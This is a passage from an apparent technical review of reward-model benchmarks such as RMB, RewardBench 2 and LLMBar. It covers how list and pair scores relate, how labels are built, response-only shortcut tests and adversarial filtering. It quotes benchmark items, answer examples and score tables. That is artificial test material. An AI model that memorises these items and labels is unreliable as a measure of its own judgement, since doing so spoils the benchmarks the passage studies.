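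The same formula gives the score for guessing. If a scalar reward model assigns scores at random, the chosen answer's score can fall anywhere from very low to very high, so $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Accuracy is then $1/(m+1)$, or 25% with three rejected answers. RMB instead has judge models compare the chosen answer with each rejected one separately. A judge that guesses at random in each comparison has $F = 0.5$ on every prompt and passes only $1/2^m$ of the lists, or 12.5% with three rejected answers. This probably explains part of why Zhou and colleagues found a larger fall for judges (19 points on helpfulness and 22 on harmlessness) than for scalar models (17 and 16).

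By the same limits, a reward model that scores 30% with nine rejected answers could have a pairwise accuracy as high as 87.5%, since $0.875^9$ is about 0.30. A drop in scores therefore shows that the answers are harder only if the new score is below $p^m$. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's maths scores meet this condition. The model scored 96.9% on RewardBench's pairs, so nine comparisons of the same difficulty would leave it with at least 75%. It scored 22% on RewardMATH, so at least 53 points of the fall must come from the solutions themselves.

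All this assumes that the builder draws the rejected answers at random, and builders often don't. Suppose a reward model always scores the chosen answer above rejected answers that contain factual errors or ignore instructions, but never above those that invent sources, and each fault accounts for a third of the rejected answers. Its pairwise accuracy is 67%, but its score with three rejected answers depends on how the builder picks them.

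| The three rejected answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Near copies of one another | 67% |
| Drawn at random | 30% |
| One with each fault | 0% |

Rejected answers that are near copies of each other make an item no harder, because a reward model that ranks the chosen answer above one of them will rank it above the others too. One of RewardBench 2's maths items comes close to this. It asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three rejected answers call it obtuse. A reward model that can recognise that an obtuse triangle needs an angle over 90° should rank the chosen answer above all three.

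Additional rejected answers help most when their faults vary, but even randomly drawn ones help if the reward model's mistakes on them are unrelated. In that case, two reward models with pairwise accuracies of 95% and 97% would score 85.7% and 91.3% on lists with three rejected answers. The gap grows from 2 points to 5.5, while the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.6. Each list therefore distinguishes the models as well as nearly three separate pairs would, or only one if the rejected answers are near copies.

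### Reading RMB's two scores

The standard deviation of the helpfulness scores is 7.6 points on pairs and 12.1 on lists, a ratio of 1.6. RMB's average pairwise accuracy is about 75%, and near that level squaring the scores widens the differences between them by a factor of about 1.5, and cubing them by about 1.7. The wider spread on lists is therefore roughly what squaring or cubing would produce. The models also rank in nearly the same order on pairs and lists, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

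For harmlessness the rank correlation is only 0.65, which Zhou and colleagues take as a reason to improve reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together. But the correlation rises to 0.91 without two models, Skywork-Critic-70B and the smaller Skywork-Critic model. The first scores 61.4% on both pairs and lists, and the second scores 57.8% on both, while every other model scores at least 12 points lower on lists than on pairs. Equal scores are possible if a judge prefers the chosen response in each list to either all the rejected ones or none of them, but it is more likely that someone entered the same number twice. The paper's suggestion that critic models are especially good at lists is based on the same two results.

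GPT-4 helped produce the labels, which also limits what a high score can show. If the lists are like the pairs, a careful reader who agrees with GPT-4 on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs would score between 57% and 75% by the formula on lists with two rejected responses, and possibly less on longer lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 70.5% is already in that range, so a much higher score would show closer agreement with GPT-4 but not necessarily better judgement.

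GPT-4o has the best overall score on RMB, and the best scalar model is Starling-RM-34B, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings. Starling beats Internlm2-7b-reward and Eurus-RM-7B on RMB but scores below both on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on diffusion reward models, list Starling at 45.5%, Internlm2 at 53.4% and Eurus at 58.1%. Similar preferences between Starling and GPT-4 could explain the difference, though the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

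Zhou and colleagues also had eight scalar reward models choose the best of five new answers to prompts from other benchmarks. List scores generally predicted the results better than pair scores. The lists and pairs came from the same scored answers, so the comparison between the two formats is fairly clean. But with only eight reward models, the result could change if one or two of them moved in the ranking.

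### How RewardBench 2 labels its answers

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 language models or from people. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two judge models agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checks the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
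| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The prompt that produced the answer |
| Ties | 102 | The builders, by hand |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt.

For Factuality, RewardBench 2 collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to make subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Each item combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. RewardBench 2 dropped about 30% of the items because Claude didn't pick the answer that GPT-4o had labelled accurate. This step checks that the chosen answer is the best of the four, but it doesn't check each rejected answer for an error.

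Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have picked the chosen answer in every item that survived. Yet when Malik and colleagues later tested it as an ordinary judge, it scored 73.3% on Factuality. The test used a different question, and tied ratings may have lowered its score. Its picks may also vary between runs, in which case some items survived because the two judges happened to agree that time.

RewardBench 2 also compared different ways of making the rejected answers. Items were hardest when models had made all the errors without being told to. This is more direct evidence that reward models find planted errors easier to spot, which was the worry about RM-Bench's Chat items. There weren't enough natural errors to fill the domain, so the final set contains both natural and planted ones. Using one model or several to write the four answers made no clear difference to difficulty.

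For its Precise Instruction Following subset, RewardBench 2 adds a rule to a real user's prompt, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. One answer obeys the rule and three break it. All four come from the same model, because otherwise a strong model's answer that broke the rule might well be better than a weak model's answer that obeyed it. For the same reason, RewardBench 2 leaves out rules that ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The remaining items were checked by hand, but Land and Bikel still flagged about a fifth of those they examined.

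For Maths, eight models answered each problem five times, and the most common answer became the provisional answer key. A small Llama model then marked the answers against it. The builders checked every item themselves, because they found even strong models unreliable at this. Voting probably favours problems that most of the models can solve. If most of them make the same mistake, the vote produces a wrong key, and the manual check should remove the problem.

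The Safety prompts in RewardBench 2 come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should refuse at least in part. The chosen answer declines and the three rejected ones comply. Most of the recent models refused so reliably that the builders had to use weaker models, and instruct others to misbehave, to get enough bad answers. A reward model that simply prefers refusals could do very well here, but the same preference is right only 64% of the time on RM-Bench's Safety items.

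Comparing RewardBench 2 with RMB shows how much the choice of answers matters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 93.3% on RewardBench 2's Safety items, where it has to rank the chosen answer above three rejected ones. It scores only 75.9% on RMB's harmlessness pairs, which have one rejected answer each. Extra rejected answers can't raise a score, so the lower score on RMB must come from its smaller quality gaps, its noisier labels or its prompts.

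### Scores by domain

The table shows some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report, in percent.

| Model | Factuality | Precise IF | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
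| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

The leading model scores 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following and 96.7% on Safety. Assuming random draws, these scores correspond to pairwise accuracies of 66 to 87% and 97 to 99%, respectively. The ranges don't overlap, so Precise Instruction Following is harder for this model regardless of the number of rejected answers.

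The arithmetic matters more for the comparison with the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and present this as evidence that the new benchmark is more challenging. They also give both scores for 17 reward models they trained. One of these scored 83.7% on RewardBench's pairs, so with three rejected answers of the same difficulty it would score between 59% and 84%. Its actual score on RewardBench 2 was 68.5%. Of the 17 models, 14 score within the range the formula predicts, and the other three fall outside it by less than 2 points. The extra rejected answers could therefore account for nearly all of the drop in these models' scores. This check is rough because the two benchmarks cover different domains.

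The two benchmarks also rank these 17 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.97, or 0.90 without three very weak models. The correlation is lower for reward models from other developers. Malik and colleagues suggest that some of those developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

An average score on RewardBench 2 can hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge whose Safety score fell from 81% to 50% after further training on general preference data. Its average fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%, because gains in other domains made up for most of the loss.

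### Results from 2026

Yue and colleagues reported one of the higher results of 2026 by giving judge models a page of instructions for each domain. A language model wrote these instructions after studying the judge's results on 100 labelled items. With them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average across the five domains other than Ties rose from 68.3% to 86.8% on the remaining items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 84.7% on the same five domains, but on the full set of items.

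The biggest gains were on Precise Instruction Following, from 45.0% to 76.1%, and on Safety, from 68.0% to 96.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could presumably recognise a refusal without the instructions, so they probably helped by specifying which considerations take priority in the benchmark's labels. The plain judge's low score therefore partly reflects different priorities. The gain on Precise Instruction Following is imprecise because only 60 items remained for the test, and the standard error is about 5.5 points.

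Liu and Wang (2026) took another approach in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, training a 4-billion-parameter judge that can write and run Python code while it checks an answer. It scored 55.0% on Precise Instruction Following, or 59.4% when it judged each answer five times. The next-best model in their comparison scored 41.9%.

In one item from another benchmark, the user asks for an answer that contains the letter p at least 15 times, and the two answers contain it 16 and 13 times. Liu and Wang's judge counted the letters with a program and was right six times out of six. A larger judge without code read both answers and picked the wrong one every time. This suggests that many low scores in the domain come from miscounting. Before training, Liu and Wang's judge scored 27.7%, barely better than guessing, so access to code wasn't enough on its own.

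Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is not in their comparison, scores 66.3% without running any code. A Qwen model of the same size trained on the same preference pairs scores 50.0%. The gap is about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be luck. It may reflect a difference between the underlying models, but it also fits the suspicion from RM-Bench that benchmark data leaked into this model's training.

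### Worse answers and equally good ones

In most of RewardBench 2, the rejected answers have a definite fault. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its items from complete rankings. For each of 240 prompts about an image, people ranked the answers of eight models. Each item uses four of those eight answers, drawn at random, and the highest-ranked is the chosen answer.

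With this method, the rejected answers can be nearly as good as the chosen one. In 35 of the 70 ways to draw four answers from eight, the chosen answer ranks just one place above the best rejected one. A reward model that prefers the runner-up loses as much credit as one that prefers the worst answer. These items test the fine distinctions a reward model has to make in use, but a lower score may reflect close calls on which people would also disagree.

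If two answers are equally good, a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer either one. RewardBench 2's Ties domain tests this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. Ordinary training doesn't teach this directly, because in every training pair, one answer is labeled better than the other.

Write $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ for the highest score among the wrong ones. The Ties score combines two tests:

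$$\text{order: } c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad\qquad \text{margin: } c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$$

Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.1 and brown 3.8. It passes the order test because even violet scores above brown. It fails the margin test because violet leads brown by only 0.3, less than the 0.9 by which red leads violet. To pass both tests, it would have to score brown below 3.2.

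The margin test matters for reinforcement learning. With these scores, a language model would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet. Training could then push it to answer "red" every time, although violet is just as correct. Doubling all the scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result of either test, so reward models with different scales can be compared fairly.

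The order test alone is strict. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, a random ranking puts every correct answer above every wrong one once in 120 times. Coarse ratings, which lower judges' scores on other items, can help here. A judge that gives every correct colour 10 and brown 2 easily passes both the order and margin tests. A judge that only picks a favourite has no margins to measure, so *VERA* warns that its Ties results, and any average that includes them, aren't comparable with the published ones.

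### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a 0.87 correlation with the accuracy of their choices. Factuality was the most predictive domain. All the answers came from one fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got too many of the questions right for the choice to matter.

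The results were different for reinforcement learning. RewardBench 2 trained the same Tulu model separately with 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. The table shows two of the results.

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
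| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model with the much higher benchmark score was better at choosing answers but barely improved the language model in training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started from a different model than the one being trained. Among reward models that matched the language model and had trained on similar prompts, scores between 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2 led to nearly the same result, around 60. Only the three very weak reward models did clearly worse. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so the number of rejected answers doesn't seem to be the cause.

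## Tests that try to pick the chosen answer without the prompt

Testing a benchmark by hiding part of each question became established in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always giving the most common label. On SNLI, the largest dataset, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common label and 89% for the best system that read both sentences. Crowd workers had written a separate SNLI hypothesis for each label, and their wording often revealed the label. Researchers still use this baseline, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural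 Language Inference* (2026).

Poliak and colleagues also describe an earlier test that is closer to reward model benchmarks, in which a system picks the better of two endings to a short story. One group got the best result of its time by ignoring the story and comparing the writing style of the endings. In a response-only baseline for a reward model benchmark, a scorer likewise tries to pick the chosen answer without seeing the prompt.

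One way to run such a test is to train a small classifier on some of the benchmark's answers and labels, without the prompts, and test it on the rest. All the answers to a prompt have to go on the same side of the split. If answers to a question about the rainbow are on both sides, the classifier can learn that "violet" goes with the chosen label and use that to label the held-out answers correctly, without learning anything that applies to other prompts.

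Another test is to give a finished reward model a blank prompt, or the prompt from a different item. This measures how often that particular model picks the chosen answer without the question, whereas a trained classifier can show that the answers contain a giveaway. Reward models rarely see blank prompts in training, so a fall in accuracy may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

A builder can also check whether chosen and rejected answers differ in surface features, such as length or the use of a stock phrase. The results are easy to understand and show what to fix, but this method finds only the features that somebody thought to check.

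### UNMASK's search through RewardBench 2

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this search. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any example, such as one that checks whether an answer has more than 300 words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't.

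After merging near-duplicates, UNMASK runs each line of code on all the data and tests whether the feature and the label go together more often than chance would explain. It corrects for the number of features tested, then repeats the test on a held-out 30% of the data. A feature survives if it is significant both times and has an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For a feature that goes with the chosen label, the odds ratio is

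$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{feature})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{feature})}{P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{no feature})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{no feature})}$$

The table shows some of the surviving features. Among answers with the feature, precision is the share that have the label in the third column. Since most RewardBench 2 items have one chosen answer and three rejected ones, an irrelevant feature would have a precision of 25% for chosen and 75% for rejected. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the pairwise accuracy of a scorer that uses only this feature and guesses when both answers have it or neither does.

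| Domain | Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 65% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | chosen | 161 | 100% | 58% |
| Safety | Negation such as "cannot", "can't" or "unable" | chosen | 10.2 | 67% | 69% |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 60% |
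| Factuality | Markdown section headers | chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 53% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% | |

The calculation for Focus goes as follows. A precision of 82% means that the odds of rejection for a long answer are 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.39 gives odds of 0.71 for a short answer, which is a 42% chance of rejection. For these two groups to average 75%, about 83% of all the answers must be long. It follows that about 90% of the rejected answers are long, compared with 60% of the chosen ones. Write $f_r$ and $f_c$ for these two shares. A scorer that prefers the answer without the feature has a pairwise accuracy of

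$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{f_r-f_c}{2} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.90-0.60}{2} = 65\%$$

The same scorer would pass about 46% of the full items, which have three rejected answers each, if the answers' lengths are independent. Guessing would pass 25%. The difference is a real artifact, because Focus is supposed to depend only on the prompt. Still, 46% is far below the 98% that the best reward model scores there. Combining features would probably raise the 46%, but Ravuru and Srivastava tested each feature separately.

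In Focus, the rejected answers tend to be longer and have more lists and bold text than the chosen ones. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the Focus result as recovering a known bias of reward models towards heavily formatted answers, but a reward model with that bias would lose points on Focus. The rejected answers respond to prompts that a language model had rewritten, and those prompts may invite longer answers than users' own prompts do. Rejected answers also tend to be longer in Ties.

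A feature can have a very high odds ratio and still do little to help a scorer pick the chosen answer. In Safety, the refusal feature has a precision of 100%, so no rejected answer in the held-out data had it, and its odds ratio would be infinite unless the calculation adds a small number to each count. If it adds the usual 0.5, the odds ratio of 161 is consistent with the feature appearing in about 22 of 135 chosen answers and none of 405 rejected ones. In most pairs neither answer has the feature, so the scorer mostly guesses and its accuracy is only 58%. Words like "cannot" have a much lower odds ratio but reach 69%, because they appear in nearly half of the chosen answers. The refusal feature also isn't strictly response-only, because its code checks what the prompt asks for.

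The figures for the stock opening in Maths are consistent with it appearing in 12 of 55 chosen answers and 2 of 165 rejected ones. The opening may just be a habit of a model that wrote some of the answers and is better at maths than the other models.

None of the 95 candidate features survived for Precise Instruction Following, as one would hope, because each item has its own rule and all four answers come from the same model. But the held-out data included only about 48 chosen answers, so the search could easily have missed a weak feature. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that some features can't be written as a simple line of code.

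Ties had the most surviving features, 195, but some of them reveal little about the benchmark. For example, naming a Harry Potter house is associated with the chosen label, presumably because a house is the right answer to one of the 102 prompts. UNMASK balances the labels when it splits the data but doesn't keep the answers to each prompt together, so a feature that works for only one prompt can appear to replicate on the held-out data.

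None of this shows that reward models use these features, because the RewardBench 2 analysis didn't include any reward models. A model may not use a feature that predicts the label. In the natural language inference part of their study, Ravuru and Srivastava edited features out of the text and measured how two trained models responded. Three features with odds ratios between 3.4 and 8.1 affected BERT's predictions but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's.

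### Style classifiers on Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, trained response-only classifiers on their own benchmark. Its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society each come from a different user, with about five criteria for what that user wants from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote a chosen answer to follow the criteria and a rejected answer to avoid them. One question's criteria include communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer suggests a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected answer covers only technical matters.

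The standard test is already a partial-input test, because the reward model sees the question and the answers but not the criteria or the user's earlier posts, which decide the label. Gemini-3-Flash still gets between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas, the best result of any model. With the criteria and the user's history, it gets 98 to 99%, which shows that the labels almost always follow from the criteria. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model with the criteria would also pass items that contain one.

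Without the deciding information, a model would reach 75% accuracy by knowing the right answer to half of the items and guessing on the rest. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Talking to one's supervisor, for example, is good advice for almost anyone. Their human ratings support this explanation, since the rejected answers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness and 0.3 to 0.5 points lower for relevance to the question on a scale from 1 to 5. The two answers therefore also differ in general quality, although Ma and colleagues say they differ only in how well they suit the user.

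To check for stylistic shortcuts, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, never splitting one user's answers between the training and test data. One uses only the frequency of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", in each answer. The other uses five measures of style, including answer length, average sentence length and the amount of punctuation. They score between 61% and 65%, so Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably identify the chosen answer and that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut.

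A score of 65% doesn't support that conclusion. Each held-out set has at least 153 pairs, so all six results are at least three standard errors above 50%. On the arts questions, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than nine of the 17 reward models that Ma and colleagues tested without further training. A scorer that doesn't use the meaning of an answer can therefore match a typical reward model on this part of the benchmark.

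The 65% may also understate the shortcut. Ma and colleagues seem to have asked the classifiers to label each answer separately, while a reward model only has to rank two answers. Suppose the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers follow two normal curves of equal width, and that labelling single answers gives an accuracy of $A$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, comparing the scores of two independent answers gives

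$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

For $A = 0.65$, this is 71%. The figure would be higher if answers to the same question tend to share features such as length, because comparing the answers cancels out what they share. A classifier that combined both sets of features, or a language model trained on the answers alone, might do better.

However, reward models may not use the cues these classifiers found, because only the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own labels. To test this, Ma and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reword every answer while keeping its meaning. The accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they don't seem to depend on exact wording.

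The test is less informative about other aspects of style. A reworded answer can keep its length, level of detail and tone, and Ma and colleagues don't report whether the style classifiers still worked on the reworded answers. If the classifiers did, the rewording left the shortcut in place. The baseline figures are also puzzling, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 68.5% in the main results but 62.0% on the original answers in this test. That gap is larger than any of the changes the test was meant to detect.

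### Removing the question or swapping it

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose among sampled maths solutions when the question is removed, when it is replaced with the wrong one, and when the second half of each solution is cut off. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, averaged over four maths tests. The two Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two Llama models chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

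| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | Wrong question | First half of solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Removing the question lowers the Skywork models' scores by less than half a point. The Llama models lose 2 to 3 points, about a quarter of their gain from selection. Using the wrong question hurts the Llama models more than any other change, but it hurts the Skywork models no more than cutting the solutions in half.

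Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, without really understanding the problem. The results with the question removed fit this conclusion, but there is a simpler explanation. A written solution usually repeats much of the question. If it says that a train travels 120 km in 2 hours and then gives the speed as 50 km/h, a reader can spot the mistake without seeing the question. A reward model might therefore rarely need the question even if it could understand it.

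The results for the wrong question are evidence against their conclusion. When the question doesn't match, none of the solutions answers it, so a reward model that checks solutions against the question has no good basis for choosing and should do about as well as no selection at all. Both Llama models fall to roughly that level, which suggests that they use the question when they are given one. In a separate test of the smaller Skywork model, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, more than removing or swapping the question did.

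Blanking the prompt tests whether the items can mostly be solved without it, while swapping in the wrong prompt tests whether the reward model uses the prompt it is given. The Llama models stayed accurate with a blank prompt, but their accuracy collapsed with the wrong one, so they were using the prompt even though the items could mostly be solved without it. Someone who had run only the blank-prompt test might have thought that the models ignored the prompt.

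Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, hid part of the answer, rather than the prompt, during training. They trained a small reward model on the Skywork preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench. It scored 75.9% after training on full answers, 76.4% after training on only the first 40% of each answer, and 69.9% after training on only the first 25%. Most of what the model learned was evidently available near the start of an answer. That could be a refusal or a stock opening, but it could also be a correct statement of the main point, and these scores don't show which of them the model learned.

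### Edits that should not change the ranking

Testing whether reward models use a feature requires changing that feature. Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including the format swap in its maths items. None of the edits should change which answer is better. Some are ordinary noise, such as typos or a paraphrase. Others are more contrived, such as adding the rejected program after the working one, where it never runs.

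Accuracy fell for all kinds of reward models, and some of the more contrived edits pushed it below 50%. Confusion alone would only push accuracy towards 50%, so scores below that suggest that the model prefers something in the worse answers, as do the low scores on LLMBar's Neighbor items. The drop caused by misleading comments in the Python items is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than a moderate drop caused by typos would be.

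Of the seven scalar reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. This doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong, since a model that is accurate on clean text can still be inaccurate on text full of typos.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence with a reward model they trained to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with a standard version trained on the same preference data. Each edited score is an average over all the edits that apply to that section.

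| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, edited | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paraphrase-trained model scored lower than the standard model on every section of the original RewardBench, but higher on three of the four sections after editing. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a judge model preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks more often. It also more often preferred the answers of language models trained on those picks. The paraphrase-trained model's win rate reached 59% in the most favourable comparison. Some of the standard model's lead on RewardBench therefore probably came from features of the wording that don't make an answer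 better.

### When a high response-only score is a fault

Suppose the prompt asks for the largest planet, the chosen answer is "Jupiter is the largest planet", and the rejected one is "Saturn is the largest planet". Anyone who knows some astronomy can pick the right answer without the prompt. The item is still valid, because the reward model is supposed to detect the false statement. Many items in JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the Factuality part of RewardBench 2 are like this. A model that can detect factual errors should do well on them even with a blank prompt. Removing every such item from a benchmark would remove most of its factual errors.

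Poliak and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. They thought a hypothesis-only model might be justified in succeeding through knowledge of the world, but not through statistical irregularities in the dataset. For reward models, the important distinction is between features that make an answer worse, such as naming the wrong planet, and features that merely tend to accompany worse answers, such as a missing section header, which usually doesn't make the answer worse itself.

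How well a scorer should do when it sees only the responses depends on how the benchmark's builder made the items. In Focus, a score clearly above chance points to an artifact. Balanced designs such as RMGAP make such a score impossible. In maths, a score well above chance is unsurprising, because a solution can contradict itself, and a scorer can detect that without the prompt.

How to interpret the result also depends on the type of scorer. A classifier based only on function words or length can't check whether Saturn is smaller than Jupiter, so if it beats chance, it must be using style. A large language model with a blank prompt could be using style, knowledge or both. Running both scorers is more informative than running either alone. If the language model gets 85% and the function-word classifier gets 51%, the errors are probably visible in the content. If both get about 70%, style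 could account for the whole result. But even a purely stylistic feature can reflect real quality, since rambling makes an answer worse.

Editing the answers gives the most direct evidence of what a classifier relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to film reviews, where words such as "awful" and "superb" are associated with the label at average odds ratios of about 5. These words aren't artifacts, because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. When GPT-4o removed the words but kept the opinion, the trained classifier's predictions changed by less than 1 percentage point on average, so it was relying on the opinion rather than on those particular words. In natural language inference, removing word overlap between the two sentences while keeping the correct label lowered the models' probability for the label that overlap suggests by 11 to 15 points, so these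 models were relying partly on the overlap itself.

In RewardBench 2's safety items, a refusal phrase marks the behaviour that the items should reward, but a scorer that always prefers refusals would also do well. Deleting the refusal phrases would leave nothing to reward. The builder would instead have to add harmless prompts, as RM-Bench does, and include enough of them that always preferring refusals scores no better than guessing.

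## Items kept because existing models fail on them

Builders can also make a benchmark harder by choosing among finished items. In adversarial filtering, they create many more candidate items than they need, run one or more existing models on them, and keep the items that these models get wrong or only sometimes get right. People then check the labels of the remaining items. This is an easy way to get low scores, but the selection depends on the models used, and filtering tends to keep items with wrong labels.

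### Three filters

Zeng and colleagues filtered the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the rejected answer often reads better than the chosen one. They had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair if more than half of its verdicts matched the intended label, then checked and edited the rest by hand.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, used weaker filter models for a benchmark of answers about images. They took pairs from five existing preference datasets and had four small models (three from the LLaVA series and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. All four got 3,785 pairs wrong by majority vote. People then discarded about three quarters of these, leaving 932. VL-RewardBench also has 318 reasoning pairs that didn't go through this filter, which makes them a useful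 comparison.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder filter. In each item, the model being tested picks the better of two answers at one step of a task, such as using a website or planning a trip. Ten models wrote the answers. For each query, Men and colleagues formed ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and three small models judged every pair in both orders. The researchers kept mostly pairs of medium difficulty and some hard ones, and three graduate students removed those with faulty labels. These two steps reduced the set from 1,443 items to 1,136.

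### How the scores changed

LLMBar allows a rough comparison, because its Natural items didn't go through the filter. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Google's PaLM 2 all scored between 77% and 82% on the Natural items. On the adversarial items, ChatGPT fell to 32% and PaLM 2 to 61%. Zeng and colleagues warn that the filter makes the items harder for ChatGPT in particular, which may explain some of the 29-point gap between the two. But LLaMA-2 wasn't used in the filtering and still fell to 33%, so the items must also contain something that misleads other models, presumably the polished rejected answer.

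Li, Wei and colleagues compared VL-RewardBench with randomly sampled pairs from the same mix of tasks. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on the random pairs, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 62.5% across the three parts of VL-RewardBench. Pairs that four small models get wrong are evidently hard for much larger models too. The table shows some of the scores in percent. The hallucination pairs test whether a judge detects when an answer describes something that isn't in the image.

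| Judge model | Part in the filter | General | Hallucination | Reasoning (not filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | filter model | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | close relative | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | larger relative | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
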